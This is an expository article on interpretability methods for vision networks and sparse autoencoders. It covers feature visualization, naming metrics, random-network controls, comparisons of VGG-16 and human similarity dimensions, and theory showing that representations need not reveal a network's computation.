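Researchers can also create images that score as high as possible on a dimension, and check whether they show the named property. This is known as activation maximisation, or feature visualization. Mahner and colleagues used StyleGAN XL, a network that turns lists of random numbers into realistic images. The procedure had four steps:

1. Generate 100,000 images from random numbers.
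2. Predict each image's score on the dimension, and keep the images with the highest scores.
3. Gradually adjust the numbers behind these images to raise the score further, while also favouring images that score high on this dimension relative to the others.
4. Compare the results with the dimension's name and its highest-scoring photographs.

If the images generated for a "round" dimension showed square objects, all in the same shade of orange, the name would be doubtful. In the examples Mahner and colleagues show, the images matched the names.

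Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Don't trust your eyes*, that a network can be manipulated so that its visualizations are completely misleading. They gave Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs, a small circuit that detected whether the input was a natural photograph or a synthetic image. A unit that responded to feathers in photographs still did so, but its visualization could be made to show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Manipulating all the visualizations in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical, without any loss of accuracy.

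A second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to VGG-16 because it also used a network that nobody had tampered with. They compared how Inception-V1 processed photographs of a class, such as cats, and visualizations of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations for cat visualizations differed from those for cat photographs about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third. The visualizations therefore produced a high score through different intermediate activations from those of the photographs they were supposed to explain.

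Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activations don't determine how a unit responds to other images. For almost any unit, there could be another with the same two extreme images that responds very differently to the rest. Someone who knows only the extremes can't even tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof covers neural networks in general, so visualizations aren't guaranteed to show how a unit behaves, although they might still be informative about many real units. The researchers recommended combining visualizations with real images, and using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them.

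Their experiments used visualizations that start from random noise, which look unlike photographs. StyleGAN XL's images are more realistic, so a network may process them more naturally. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that when a generator makes the images, it is hard to tell which features come from the network under study and which come from the generator. Suppose a dimension responds to metal bars, and the generator usually draws bars as cages with animals inside. The images would then show animals, and "animal" would seem like a good name for the dimension.

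Newer methods try to produce natural-looking images in other ways. *Sparks of Explainability* presents one that works on large modern networks without a strong generator and adds a heatmap showing where the relevant feature is in the image. To make the images easier to understand, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the process using statistics of the network's responses to real images and a measure of which information inside the network is relevant. But even an easily understood image shows only what produces a high score, so it gives little information about the images that score low.

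### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Most of these tests start from images with high scores, so they are bad at detecting names that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to pets, so it is active for the first three. There are several ways to measure how well a name fits:

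| Name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at the active images gives the first column, which can't distinguish "pet" from "animal" because all three images fit both names. The second column can't rule out names that are too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" get the same perfect score as "pet". Of the three measures, only the overlap singles out the right name. It is the number of images that are active and fit the name, divided by the number that are active, fit the name, or both.

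Mahner and colleagues found that some photographs of animals scored very low on VGG-16's animal-related dimension, while cages and mesh scored high, so "animal" is both too broad and too narrow a name for it. They discovered this only by comparing the dimension with its human counterpart, because the heatmaps and generated images had not revealed the problem. If a dimension responds to most animals, its highest-scoring images can all show animals, and so can the images generated to maximise it.

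Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to design two tests of the measures. They took units with known correct names and listed the images that fit each name. In the "missing labels" test, they removed a random half of these images, as if the name were too narrow. In the "extra labels" test, they added random images until the list was twice as long, as if the name were too broad. A good measure should score the altered lists lower than the originals.

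Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the named property. The share of images that activated the unit and fit the name failed completely, because it never dropped when the list became too long.

The failures occurred mainly because many properties are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show a property, and a name that is too broad applies to those 100 and 100 others. Someone who used the name to predict which images show the property would be right about 9,900 images, or 99%, but the overlap would be only 0.5.

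How researchers choose the images therefore matters as much as how they score the name. When Oikarinen and colleagues chose images evenly from the whole set, correlation detected overly broad names for 99.9% of units. When they took half of the images from those with the highest activations, it did so for only 60.3%. But choosing evenly requires many images when a property is rare. If only 1% of images show the property, 100 random images will contain about one example.

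Another common approach is to generate images from the name and check whether they score highly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this favours names that are too narrow. If someone tests the name "dog" on our pet unit by generating dogs, every image will activate it, and the test won't show that cats activate it too.

### Predicting scores from the name

A good name for a dimension should let people predict how images score on it. To test this, researchers could give the name to people who have never seen the dimension's images, show them new photographs from the whole range of scores, and ask them to guess which ones score high. The photographs should not include any used to choose the name, because a name that fits only those examples would then seem more accurate than it is. Mahner and colleagues do not report a test like this for VGG-16.

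Researchers who study language models routinely test a dimension's name by checking how well it predicts what activates the dimension, usually with another model in place of people. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applied this test to the features, or directions, that sparse autoencoders find. For each feature, a language model read up to 15 pieces of text that activated it strongly and wrote a short description. A second copy of the model read the description and predicted which of 100 other pieces of text would activate the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The average accuracy for an ordinary sparse autoencoder was 90%.

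This is less impressive than it sounds, because an even split between active and inactive examples lets overly broad names score well. In the earlier example, 1% of the items have the property and the name applies to twice as many. Only about 1% of the inactive items would fit the name, so a test with 50 of them would usually produce one mistake or none. The broad name would have an expected accuracy of about 99.5%.

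### Random and untrained networks

A dimension can have an accurate name without being something the network learned. Photographs differ in colour and brightness, and a network with random parameters will pass on some of these differences. It might therefore have an accurately named "green" dimension without having learned anything. Researchers can check for this by running the same procedure on an untrained network.

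In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe the features and tested how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. The predictions were better for the trained versions of the smaller models, but about equally good for both versions of the larger ones. As a control, the researchers kept the trained model but replaced its input with noise that had no consistent relation to the words. The descriptions then predicted feature activity little better than chance.

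The features of the random and trained models still differed. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to a single word or part of a word. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been correct, but a high accuracy score didn't show whether a feature resulted from training. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and directly measuring how abstract the features are.

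*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, contains a similar comparison between a trained model and a random one. The descriptions of features were only slightly more accurate for the trained model. A test of whether a few features were enough to identify a given concept, such as the sentiment of a text, distinguished the two models much better. This suggests that it helps to choose the concept in advance instead of finding a description that fits a feature.

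Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. In one version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The descriptions of this version's features were 88% accurate on average, almost as accurate as the ordinary version's 90%.

The directions in this version weren't entirely random, though. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical. A direction could still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point, far more than two random directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a stricter version, the researchers fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active, and only about 30% of the features had descriptions with an accuracy above 70%. So learning does make a difference,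 but a high average accuracy isn't enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by adding up a random selection from 3,200 features, some of which were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An embedding that reproduces a network's similarities well could also fail to recover the network's features, and people might still find names for its dimensions.

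None of these experiments with sparse autoencoders used images, so the numbers may differ for networks that process photographs. The closest evidence for vision comes from the 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues, who derived dimensions from untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise. These dimensions hardly ever matched those of trained networks. The dimensions that many networks share, which are also the easiest to name, are therefore unlikely to come from the images or the method alone. But this comparison measured whether dimensions recur, not whether people can name them. To find out how much they can infer about training from a name, researchers would also have to mix dimensions from an untrained VGG-16 with those from the trained one, and ask raters who don't know which is which to name them all.

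## Comparing a network's dimensions with human ones

A network dimension that is aptly named "animal" may still differ from people's animal dimension. Mahner and colleagues (2025) therefore compared VGG-16's 70 dimensions with the 68 they had derived from human choices. Both embeddings cover the same 1,854 THINGS objects, so the researchers could compare the scores object by object.

### How well the dimensions match

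The researchers first compared the two embeddings using representational similarity analysis (RSA). The similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55, so each explains about 30% of the variance in the other (0.55² ≈ 0.30). They then correlated the individual dimensions to find the closest matches. The best pair had a correlation of 0.80, and the other pairs had lower correlations.

Mahner and colleagues needed 40 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance that the full comparison explained, so the overall correlation of 0.55 reflects many dimensions, including some that match only loosely, rather than just a few well-matched ones.

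Two dimensions can differ substantially even when their correlation is 0.80. Suppose 200 of the 1,854 objects are animals, and the human dimension is 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else. The network's dimension is 1 for only 160 of the animals and for 30 other objects, and 0 for the rest. The correlation would still be 0.80, although the network's dimension misses a fifth of the animals.

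To find such exceptions, Mahner and colleagues looked for images that scored high on a human dimension but low on its counterpart in the network, or the other way round. They found that VGG-16's animal-related dimension leaves out some animals and includes cages and mesh. Similarly, the network's string-related dimension includes objects that aren't like string, while the human one contains only string-like things.

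The cages have several possible explanations. The network may have learned from photographs of caged animals that bars and animals go together, or it may respond to a fine, repeating texture that fur and mesh share. A researcher could test the first explanation by editing the bars out of a picture of a caged parrot and measuring how far the score falls, and the second by smoothing the parrot's feathers while leaving the bars in place. Comparing the network with people doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it helps researchers find the images to investigate.

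### The visual bias

The raters who judged whether each dimension was interpretable also judged whether it was visual or semantic. Images that score high on a visual dimension look alike, for example because they are all round or green. Images that score high on a semantic dimension show things of the same kind or with the same use, such as food or tools. Semantic dimensions dominated the human embedding, while visual ones dominated VGG-16's. Mahner and colleagues call this difference a visual bias and see it as a sign that people and networks use different strategies to represent images.

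The researchers also found this bias in four networks besides VGG-16. Within VGG-16, it was weakest in the penultimate layer. It was also smaller in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

Captions may have reduced CLIP's bias, because they usually mention what is in a picture and often leave out its colours and textures. But CLIP's training images also differed from VGG-16's. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of networks by how often they chose the same odd one out as people. Networks trained on images with text did substantially better than those trained on ImageNet, the source of VGG-16's 1,000 classes, but so did networks that learned to classify larger and more varied sets of images without text. The size and design of the network made almost no difference.

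Some of the bias may come from the choice of photographs. VGG-16's embedding needed visual dimensions to capture differences among its 13 photographs of each object, whereas the human embedding used only one photograph per object. Fitting both embeddings to the same 1,854 photographs would show how much this contributes to the bias.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem for conclusions about strategy. To produce its answer, VGG-16 scores each class with a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations. Information that has a large effect on the dot products can have little effect on these scores. For example, many activations might depend on the colour of the background, but if their effects cancel out in every class score, that colour won't influence the answer.

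Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, in networks trained with the standard objective for classification, the class scores consistently agreed with people's odd-one-out choices more often than the penultimate layer did. So an analysis of the penultimate layer may make a network seem less human-like than an analysis of its output would. This doesn't show that the final step, from the penultimate layer to the class scores, removes visual information in particular. To test that, researchers would have to derive dimensions from the class scores too, and have people rate them in the same way.

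The results also depend on the rule used to compute the network's choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosine similarity because it nearly always matched people's choices at least as well as the dot product did. VGG-16 has no built-in rule for this task, so the visual bias describes the choices researchers get by applying the dot product to one of its layers.

### Judging similarity and recognising objects

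The participants' task differed from the one VGG-16 learned. A participant who puts a tomato with a glass of milk because both are food has to recognise the tomato first. They may recognise it by its colour, shape and texture, and only then use what they know about tomatoes. If so, their choices will mostly reflect that knowledge, and the dimensions will be semantic even though recognition was visual.

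VGG-16's penultimate layer comes just before the layer that classifies the object. The comparison may therefore be between what people know about an object after recognising it and what the network computes to recognise it. A person and a network could recognise tomatoes in the same way and still produce very different embeddings.

Shoham, Grosbard and colleagues (2024) studied how much visual and semantic information contribute to people's mental representations of familiar faces and objects. To separate the two, they used networks trained on images, on text, or on pairs of images and text. Visual information contributed more when participants were looking at the images, and semantic information contributed more when they recalled them from memory. The balance between appearance and meaning in human representations therefore changes with the task, so a single human embedding can't be the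 standard for every task.

The result also depends on what people are asked to judge. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the intermediate layers of small networks match human judgements best when people judge how much a distorted picture resembles the original, but the last layers match best when people pick the odd one out among different objects. Someone who used only the first task would conclude that human similarity judgements depend on fairly simple visual properties.

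Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), who compared people's odd-one-out choices with both network activations and brain activity. Both the activations and the brain activity separated the odd one out from the other images when it belonged to a different category, but neither separated natural images from synthetic scrambled ones. Some stages of human vision may therefore resemble a network more closely than people's final judgements do. Differences between a network and those judgements could arise in later stages, which may be unnecessary for a network trained only to name objects.

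Mahner and colleagues made two checks that bear on the visual bias. First, they ran an additional experiment to test the effect of the instructions, which could influence whether participants attend to what objects look like or what they are for. But participants judge similarity whatever the instructions, so the experiment can't show which information they use to recognise an object.

For the second check, the researchers used text embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, to validate the findings about visual and semantic dimensions. The main text of the paper's January 2025 version reports a "similar pattern of visual bias", whereas the appendix reports a "very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks". The first description supports the raters' judgements, but the second, taken literally, would mean that people and networks favour semantic dimensions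 about equally, which contradicts the main finding. The discrepancy may just be poor wording, but until it is resolved, the check adds little support for the visual bias.

### Reweighting the activations

A network can contain the information people use and still make different odd-one-out choices. Imagine a layer with only two units, one that responds to red and one that responds to food:

| | red | food |
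|---|---|---|
| tomato | 3 | 1 |
| lipstick | 3 | 0 |
| glass of milk | 0 | 1 |

The tomato and the lipstick have a dot product of 9, while the tomato and the milk have a dot product of 1, so the milk is the odd one out. But if we divide the "red" column by three and multiply the "food" column by three, the tomato and the milk score 9 and the tomato and the lipstick score 1, so the lipstick is the odd one out. Rescaling the columns changes how much each one counts without adding any information about the objects.

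Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with real networks. Let x be the activation vector of an image. They looked for a square matrix A such that the similarity of images i and j is

(Axᵢ) · (Axⱼ)

The matrix A can strengthen or weaken each activation and combine activations. The researchers turned the similarities into probabilities using the same softmax formula as SPoSE, and adjusted A to make people's choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the squares of the numbers in A discouraged large values.

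For a layer with 4,096 units, the matrix A has almost 17 million entries, so it could easily fit peculiarities of the objects used to train it. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore divided the objects into two groups, fitted A to one, and tested it on the other. The reweighted similarities still agreed with people's choices much better than the original ones.

The matrix fitted to the THINGS choices also made the networks' similarities more like those from two earlier experiments, in which 20 participants each arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together. It had evidently learned something about how people compare objects that wasn't limited to the odd-one-out task.

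Researchers have also fitted linear models that use a network's activations to predict an image's scores on the 49 dimensions of Zheng and colleagues' human embedding. They then used the predicted scores to estimate how similar people would find new images. For 48 objects outside the THINGS collection, estimates that combined eight networks had a correlation of 0.90 with how similar people actually found the objects. When people rated the same images on the 49 dimensions, the similarities computed from their ratings had a correlation of only 0.84. Combining the ratings with the networks' predictions did not significantly improve the correlation.

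This result shows that the networks have most of the information needed to predict broad similarities, so the visual bias can't simply mean that information about meaning is missing. It doesn't establish that the networks use much the same information as people, because the linear models learned from human data which activations to use and how much weight to give them. The networks may weight those activations differently when they classify an image.

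The predictions were also much worse within a single category. For sets containing only animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables, the correlation never exceeded 0.54. The human choices used for fitting covered a wide range of objects and included few comparisons among, for example, three vegetables. The poor predictions may therefore reflect gaps in the human data as well as gaps in what the networks represent.

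Reweighting can also make networks look more alike than they are. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues trained nine different networks and fitted a weighted combination of each network's activation patterns to brain data. All nine could then predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. A good match after fitting therefore gives us little reason to think that any one of these networks works as the brain does.

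It therefore helps to distinguish three possibilities for a kind of information, such as whether something is food:

| The information is | Effect of reweighting on agreement with people | Role in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absent from the layer | none | none |
| present but weakly weighted | improves it | possibly large |
| present but unused | may improve it | none |

A property is "weakly weighted" here if it has little effect on the similarities between images, which the researchers compute as dot products, and "unused" if it doesn't affect the network's answers. A weakly weighted property might still decide between two similar classes, and one with a large effect on the similarities might not influence any class score.

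Reweighting is a good way to show that information is present, but not that it is absent. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks represented food and animals well but did worse on choices that depended on sport or royalty, especially if they had been trained on ImageNet alone. A crown, a throne and a sceptre don't look much alike, so training a network only to name objects is unlikely to make it group them together. But reweighting can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it could miss royalty if a network encoded it in a more complicated way.

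### Retraining networks towards human judgements

Another approach is to change the network itself. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* introduced AligNet, a method for doing this. People organise their knowledge in a hierarchy, from fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, to broad ones, such as between living and man-made things. Networks don't capture all of these levels accurately, and AligNet addresses this difference.

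In AligNet, the researchers first train a "teacher" network to imitate human similarity judgements, then use it to retrain other networks so that the similarities between images in those networks become more like the teacher's. The teacher is useful because it can generate as many judgements as the researchers need, while people have judged only a tiny fraction of the possible triplets.

Networks retrained with AligNet agreed better with people on several similarity tasks, including one that covered different levels of the hierarchy. They also generalised better and were more robust on images unlike those in their training data. AligNet changes the network itself, whereas reweighting the similarities after training leaves the network's answers unchanged. The results suggest that a more human-like representation can improve a network's performance.

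Retraining experiments provide less information about the networks' original strategies, because retraining changes many parameters at once and may improve performance for reasons unrelated to any particular dimension. A network that learns to arrange food, tools and animals as people do could also still recognise each of them by its texture. To find out whether its strategy had become more human, researchers would need to test it on images in which texture and shape correspond to different objects.

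### Dimensions that networks share

The visual bias might lead one to expect that networks mainly have visual dimensions in common. In their 2026 study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues found something different. They gave each dimension a "universality" score, which measures how consistently it recurs in other networks. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Derive 50 dimensions from each network, using the same 22,248 THINGS photographs.
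2. For each pair of networks, match every dimension in one with a different dimension in the other, so that the matches are as close as possible overall.
3. Measure how close each match is, using the square of the cosine similarity between the two columns of scores.
4. Average the results for each dimension over all the other networks, and correct for the similarity that would arise by chance.

A score near 0 means that a dimension recurs no more often than by chance, and 1 would mean that every other network has an identical one. The highest score was 0.54, while dimensions from repeated fits to the same network typically reached 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions therefore differ between networks by more than variation between fits can explain.

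Raters classified 80% of the widely shared dimensions as semantic or as both semantic and visual, but they couldn't interpret most of the least shared ones. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same regardless of how widely the dimensions were shared.

The researchers also used a measure that doesn't rely on raters, η², to find how much each dimension depends on the kind of object in the photograph. It is the share of the variance in a dimension's scores that comes from differences between object categories. Suppose two photographs show tomatoes and two show bananas. If the tomatoes both score 3 and the bananas both score 0, all of the variance is between the categories, and η² is 1. If instead one tomato and one banana score 3 because they have dark backgrounds, and the others score 0, the average is the same for both fruits and η² is 0.

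In the most widely shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance lay between categories. In the least shared tenth, about 71% lay within categories, so these dimensions mostly distinguish photographs of the same kind of object. Across all 8,100 dimensions, the share of variance between categories (η²) correlated with universality at 0.63.

The THINGS photographs don't seem to fully explain which dimensions networks share. Universality scores were largely consistent when Mahner and colleagues replaced those photographs with ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints in cluttered scenes. At each of three earlier stages of the networks, the more widely shared dimensions were also easier to interpret, and they became more semantic in later layers. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined over 200,000 dimensions from networks of many designs and also found shared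 dimensions at every depth, some reflecting simple image statistics and others reflecting meaning.

A network's design, size and accuracy hardly affected how widely its dimensions recurred in other networks. The training task mattered more in one comparison of networks with the same design and training images. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks converge because they all learn from the same visual world, but acknowledge that most of the 162 networks were built for tasks that people find useful. Part of the convergence may therefore come from the tasks, since training a network to sort images into human categories tends to make it represent those categories.

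The shared dimensions are also more human-like. Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, and used each half to predict people's odd-one-out choices. Predictions from the more universal half were right 42% of the time and those from the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more universal half also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Universality had increased in eight of nine networks retrained towards human judgements.

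A perfect model could predict about 67% of people's choices, so at 42% the more universal dimensions cover only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and the best possible result. Reweighting them might improve the predictions.

### Shared concepts and the visual bias

The 2025 study found that visual dimensions made up a larger share of a network's dimensions than of people's, while the 2026 study found that the dimensions networks have in common are mostly semantic. Both can be true, since a network may have semantic dimensions in common with many other networks and also many other dimensions that people don't have.

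The other dimensions contribute just as much to a network's similarities as the shared ones. Within a network, the typical correlation between a dimension's contribution and its universality was only 0.08. Looking only at the shared dimensions would therefore give the mistaken impression that networks organise images much as people do.

In 2026, raters called most of the less shared dimensions uninterpretable. If these dimensions account for the visual bias, one would expect raters to call many of them visual. In 2025, by contrast, uninterpretable dimensions made up only about 8% of VGG-16's embedding.

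The variance measurements suggest an explanation. The least shared dimensions mostly distinguish photographs of the same kind of object, so they must depend on features of the particular picture, such as texture, viewpoint or colour. They may be visual without having a property people can easily spot. The raters in 2025 had labels from 12 other people to help them, so they may have called such dimensions visual when the online raters in 2026 saw no pattern in them.

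Differences in method, such as the similarity measure, could also explain the discrepancy. VGG-16 was one of the 162 networks, but the raters judged a selection of dimensions that represented all the networks together, so their percentages don't describe VGG-16 itself. The most direct way to resolve this would be to have the same people rate both sets of VGG-16's dimensions and the human ones, without knowing where each came from.

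## Why a representation need not show the computation

Two networks can give identical answers even when different properties contribute most to the similarities between images in each network. The properties that contribute most to these similarities in VGG-16 therefore may not be the ones that most influence its answers, so the visual bias may not reveal the network's strategy.

### A network with two features

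A small hypothetical network receives two numbers for each image, "animal" and "round". Each number is 1 if the image has the property and −1 if it doesn't, and all four combinations are equally common. The network passes the numbers through a hidden layer with two units and must then reproduce both numbers as its output.

The simplest solution multiplies each number by 1 in both layers, so both weight matrices equal the identity matrix. The hidden units then copy the inputs, and each feature accounts for half of the variance in the hidden layer. If the network instead multiplies "animal" by 10 in the first layer and by 0.1 in the second, and leaves "round" alone, the output is the same, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. But in the hidden layer, "animal" has a variance of 100 and "round" has a variance of 1, so "animal" accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%.

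This also changes which images seem to belong together. A curled-up hedgehog is a round animal, a giraffe is an animal that isn't round, and a ball is round but not an animal. Their dot products in the hidden layer depend on the first-layer weights:

| | animal × 1, round × 1 | animal × 10, round × 1 | animal × 1, round × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedgehog and giraffe | 0 | 99 | −99 |
| hedgehog and ball | 0 | −99 | 99 |
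| giraffe and ball | −2 | −101 | −101 |
| odd one out | giraffe or ball | ball | giraffe |

If the second layer compensates for the first, all three networks produce the same output for every image. Yet in an odd-one-out test, one of them would appear to rely on "animal" and another on "round". If we add a brick, which has neither property, RSA on the four images gives a correlation of −0.48 between the networks in the last two columns.

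Rotating the axes of an embedding doesn't change the similarities, but stretching the activations, as here, changes them. So a researcher could reproduce the similarities perfectly, choose the right axes, and still misjudge how much each feature affects the output.

### Which solutions fix the similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom such networks have. They studied networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear steps. For an input x, the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, leaves the output unchanged:

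(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

In our example, Q multiplies "animal" by 10. Other choices of Q can stretch, squash or mix the hidden activations, and so change the similarities between images.

Braun and colleagues derived equations for every pair of weight matrices that minimises the error on the training data. The equations hold for any training data, as long as the error measure is convex and differentiable, like the squared error, and the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output. The researchers then picked out three special groups of solutions, each of which also keeps some other quantity as small as possible. They measured size by the sum of squares:

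| Solutions | What else they minimise | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| general linear | nothing | almost any |
| least-squares | the size of the combined matrix W₂W₁ | almost any |
| minimum representation-norm | the size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | only one |
| minimum weight-norm | the size of W₁ and W₂ | only one |

Braun and colleagues call a representation "task-specific" if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and "task-agnostic" if the matrix also depends on the network's particular weights. To show how much task-agnostic representations can vary, they took a network that had to place items in a hierarchy and found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar representations.

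In our two-feature network, the weights are smallest when they are the same for both features. If the weights for "animal" are a and 1/a, the sum of their squares is a² + 1/a², which is lowest when a is 1. If the task required the "animal" output to be nine times as large as the "round" output, the smallest weights for "animal" would be 3 in both layers, and "animal" would account for 90% of the hidden variance. So in a minimum weight-norm network, a feature's share of the variance does reflect the size of its effect on the output.

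Whether RSA can compare functions therefore depends on the kind of solution each network has learned. Braun and colleagues tested this by moving networks randomly through each group of solutions. When at least one of the two networks being compared was task-agnostic, RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Correlations between task-specific networks were stable, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function still didn't match perfectly.

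### Noise in the weights and in the input

Braun and colleagues found that a task-specific representation makes a network robust to noise in its weights, such as fluctuations in the strength of synapses in a brain. This advantage might push a network towards such a representation.

The two-feature network shows why. Suppose every weight varies randomly by a small amount, including the weights of zero that connect "animal" to "round". The hidden activations multiply the noise in the second layer's weights, so large activations make that noise more harmful. The second layer's weights multiply the noise from the first layer, so large weights there are harmful too. If the noise in each weight has a variance of s², the expected squared error over both outputs is about

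2s²(a² + 1/a² + 2)

This is 8s² when a is 1 and 204s² when a is 10, so the lopsided network's error is about 25 times as large. For the general case, Braun and colleagues proved that if the noise in the two layers' weights has suitable relative sizes, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error.

Input noise has no such effect, because it passes through both layers and the resulting error depends only on the combined matrix W₂W₁, which is the same whether a is 1 or 10. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, but these still allow almost any similarity matrix. Accuracy on new images also depends only on the combined matrix. A network that performs well on blurred or unfamiliar photographs could therefore still have a task-agnostic representation.

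Networks like VGG-16 also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting negative activations to zero. Nobody has equations for all the solutions of such networks, so Braun and colleagues ran simulations. They trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

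They also changed the network without altering its output on the training images, for example by adding units with no outgoing connections, or by duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Without noise, none of the changes increased the error on test images. With noise in the weights, the networks with extra or rescaled units deteriorated faster than the originals, though duplicated units helped average out some of the noise. The simulations show that nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs with different representations. But the researchers made the odd representations on purpose, so the simulations don't show how often training produces them.

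### An easy feature and a hard one

Ordinary training can also produce lopsided representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. The networks learned both features perfectly and computed both answers from the penultimate layer in the same way.

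Lampinen and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the layer represented a feature by calculating how much of the variance in the layer's activations they could predict from the feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature.

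The weakly represented feature still determined one of the answers. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input without affecting the other answer, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its two values were closer together in the activations.

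Summaries of the activations can easily miss such a feature. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. When the researchers kept only the top two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one to even lower-ranked directions.

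RSA has the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature with networks that had learned only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the hard feature alone didn't look very similar even to each other.

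Comparing dot products magnifies differences in variance. As a simplified example, suppose the easy feature has a variance of 50 and the hard one a variance of 5, and ignore everything else in the layer. The easy feature raises or lowers the similarity of each pair by 50, and the hard feature by 5. Since variance depends on squares, the easy feature contributes 100 times as much variance to the similarity matrix. For a large set of images, this matrix would have a correlation of 0.995 with the matrix of a network that represents only the easy feature in the same way, and 0.10 with the matrix of one that represents only the hard feature. In the experiments, the researchers got similar results with cosine distance, so normalising the activations doesn't solve the problem.

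### Why easy features take up more variance

Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to end up with stronger representations, which partly explains the gap between easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the stronger representation.

The other reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two digits, X and Y, is 1. One network might have a hidden unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Another network might have units for "only X" and "only Y", and add them:

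| Digits that are 1 | "at least one", "both" | "only X", "only Y" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| X | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks give the right answer, but the first can't distinguish X alone from Y alone, and the second can't distinguish having neither from having both. No transformation can turn one representation into the other, because each has lost information that the other keeps. Much of the activity that helps compute the feature also doesn't follow the feature's value, so a researcher who looks only for that value will underestimate how much activity contributes.

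To account for this, the researchers counted all the variance they could predict from the pattern of the four relevant digits. With this correction, the gap remained large when the network learned both features together, but it vanished when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight advantage. A researcher studying an unfamiliar network couldn't make this correction, because it requires knowing which inputs matter to the hidden feature.

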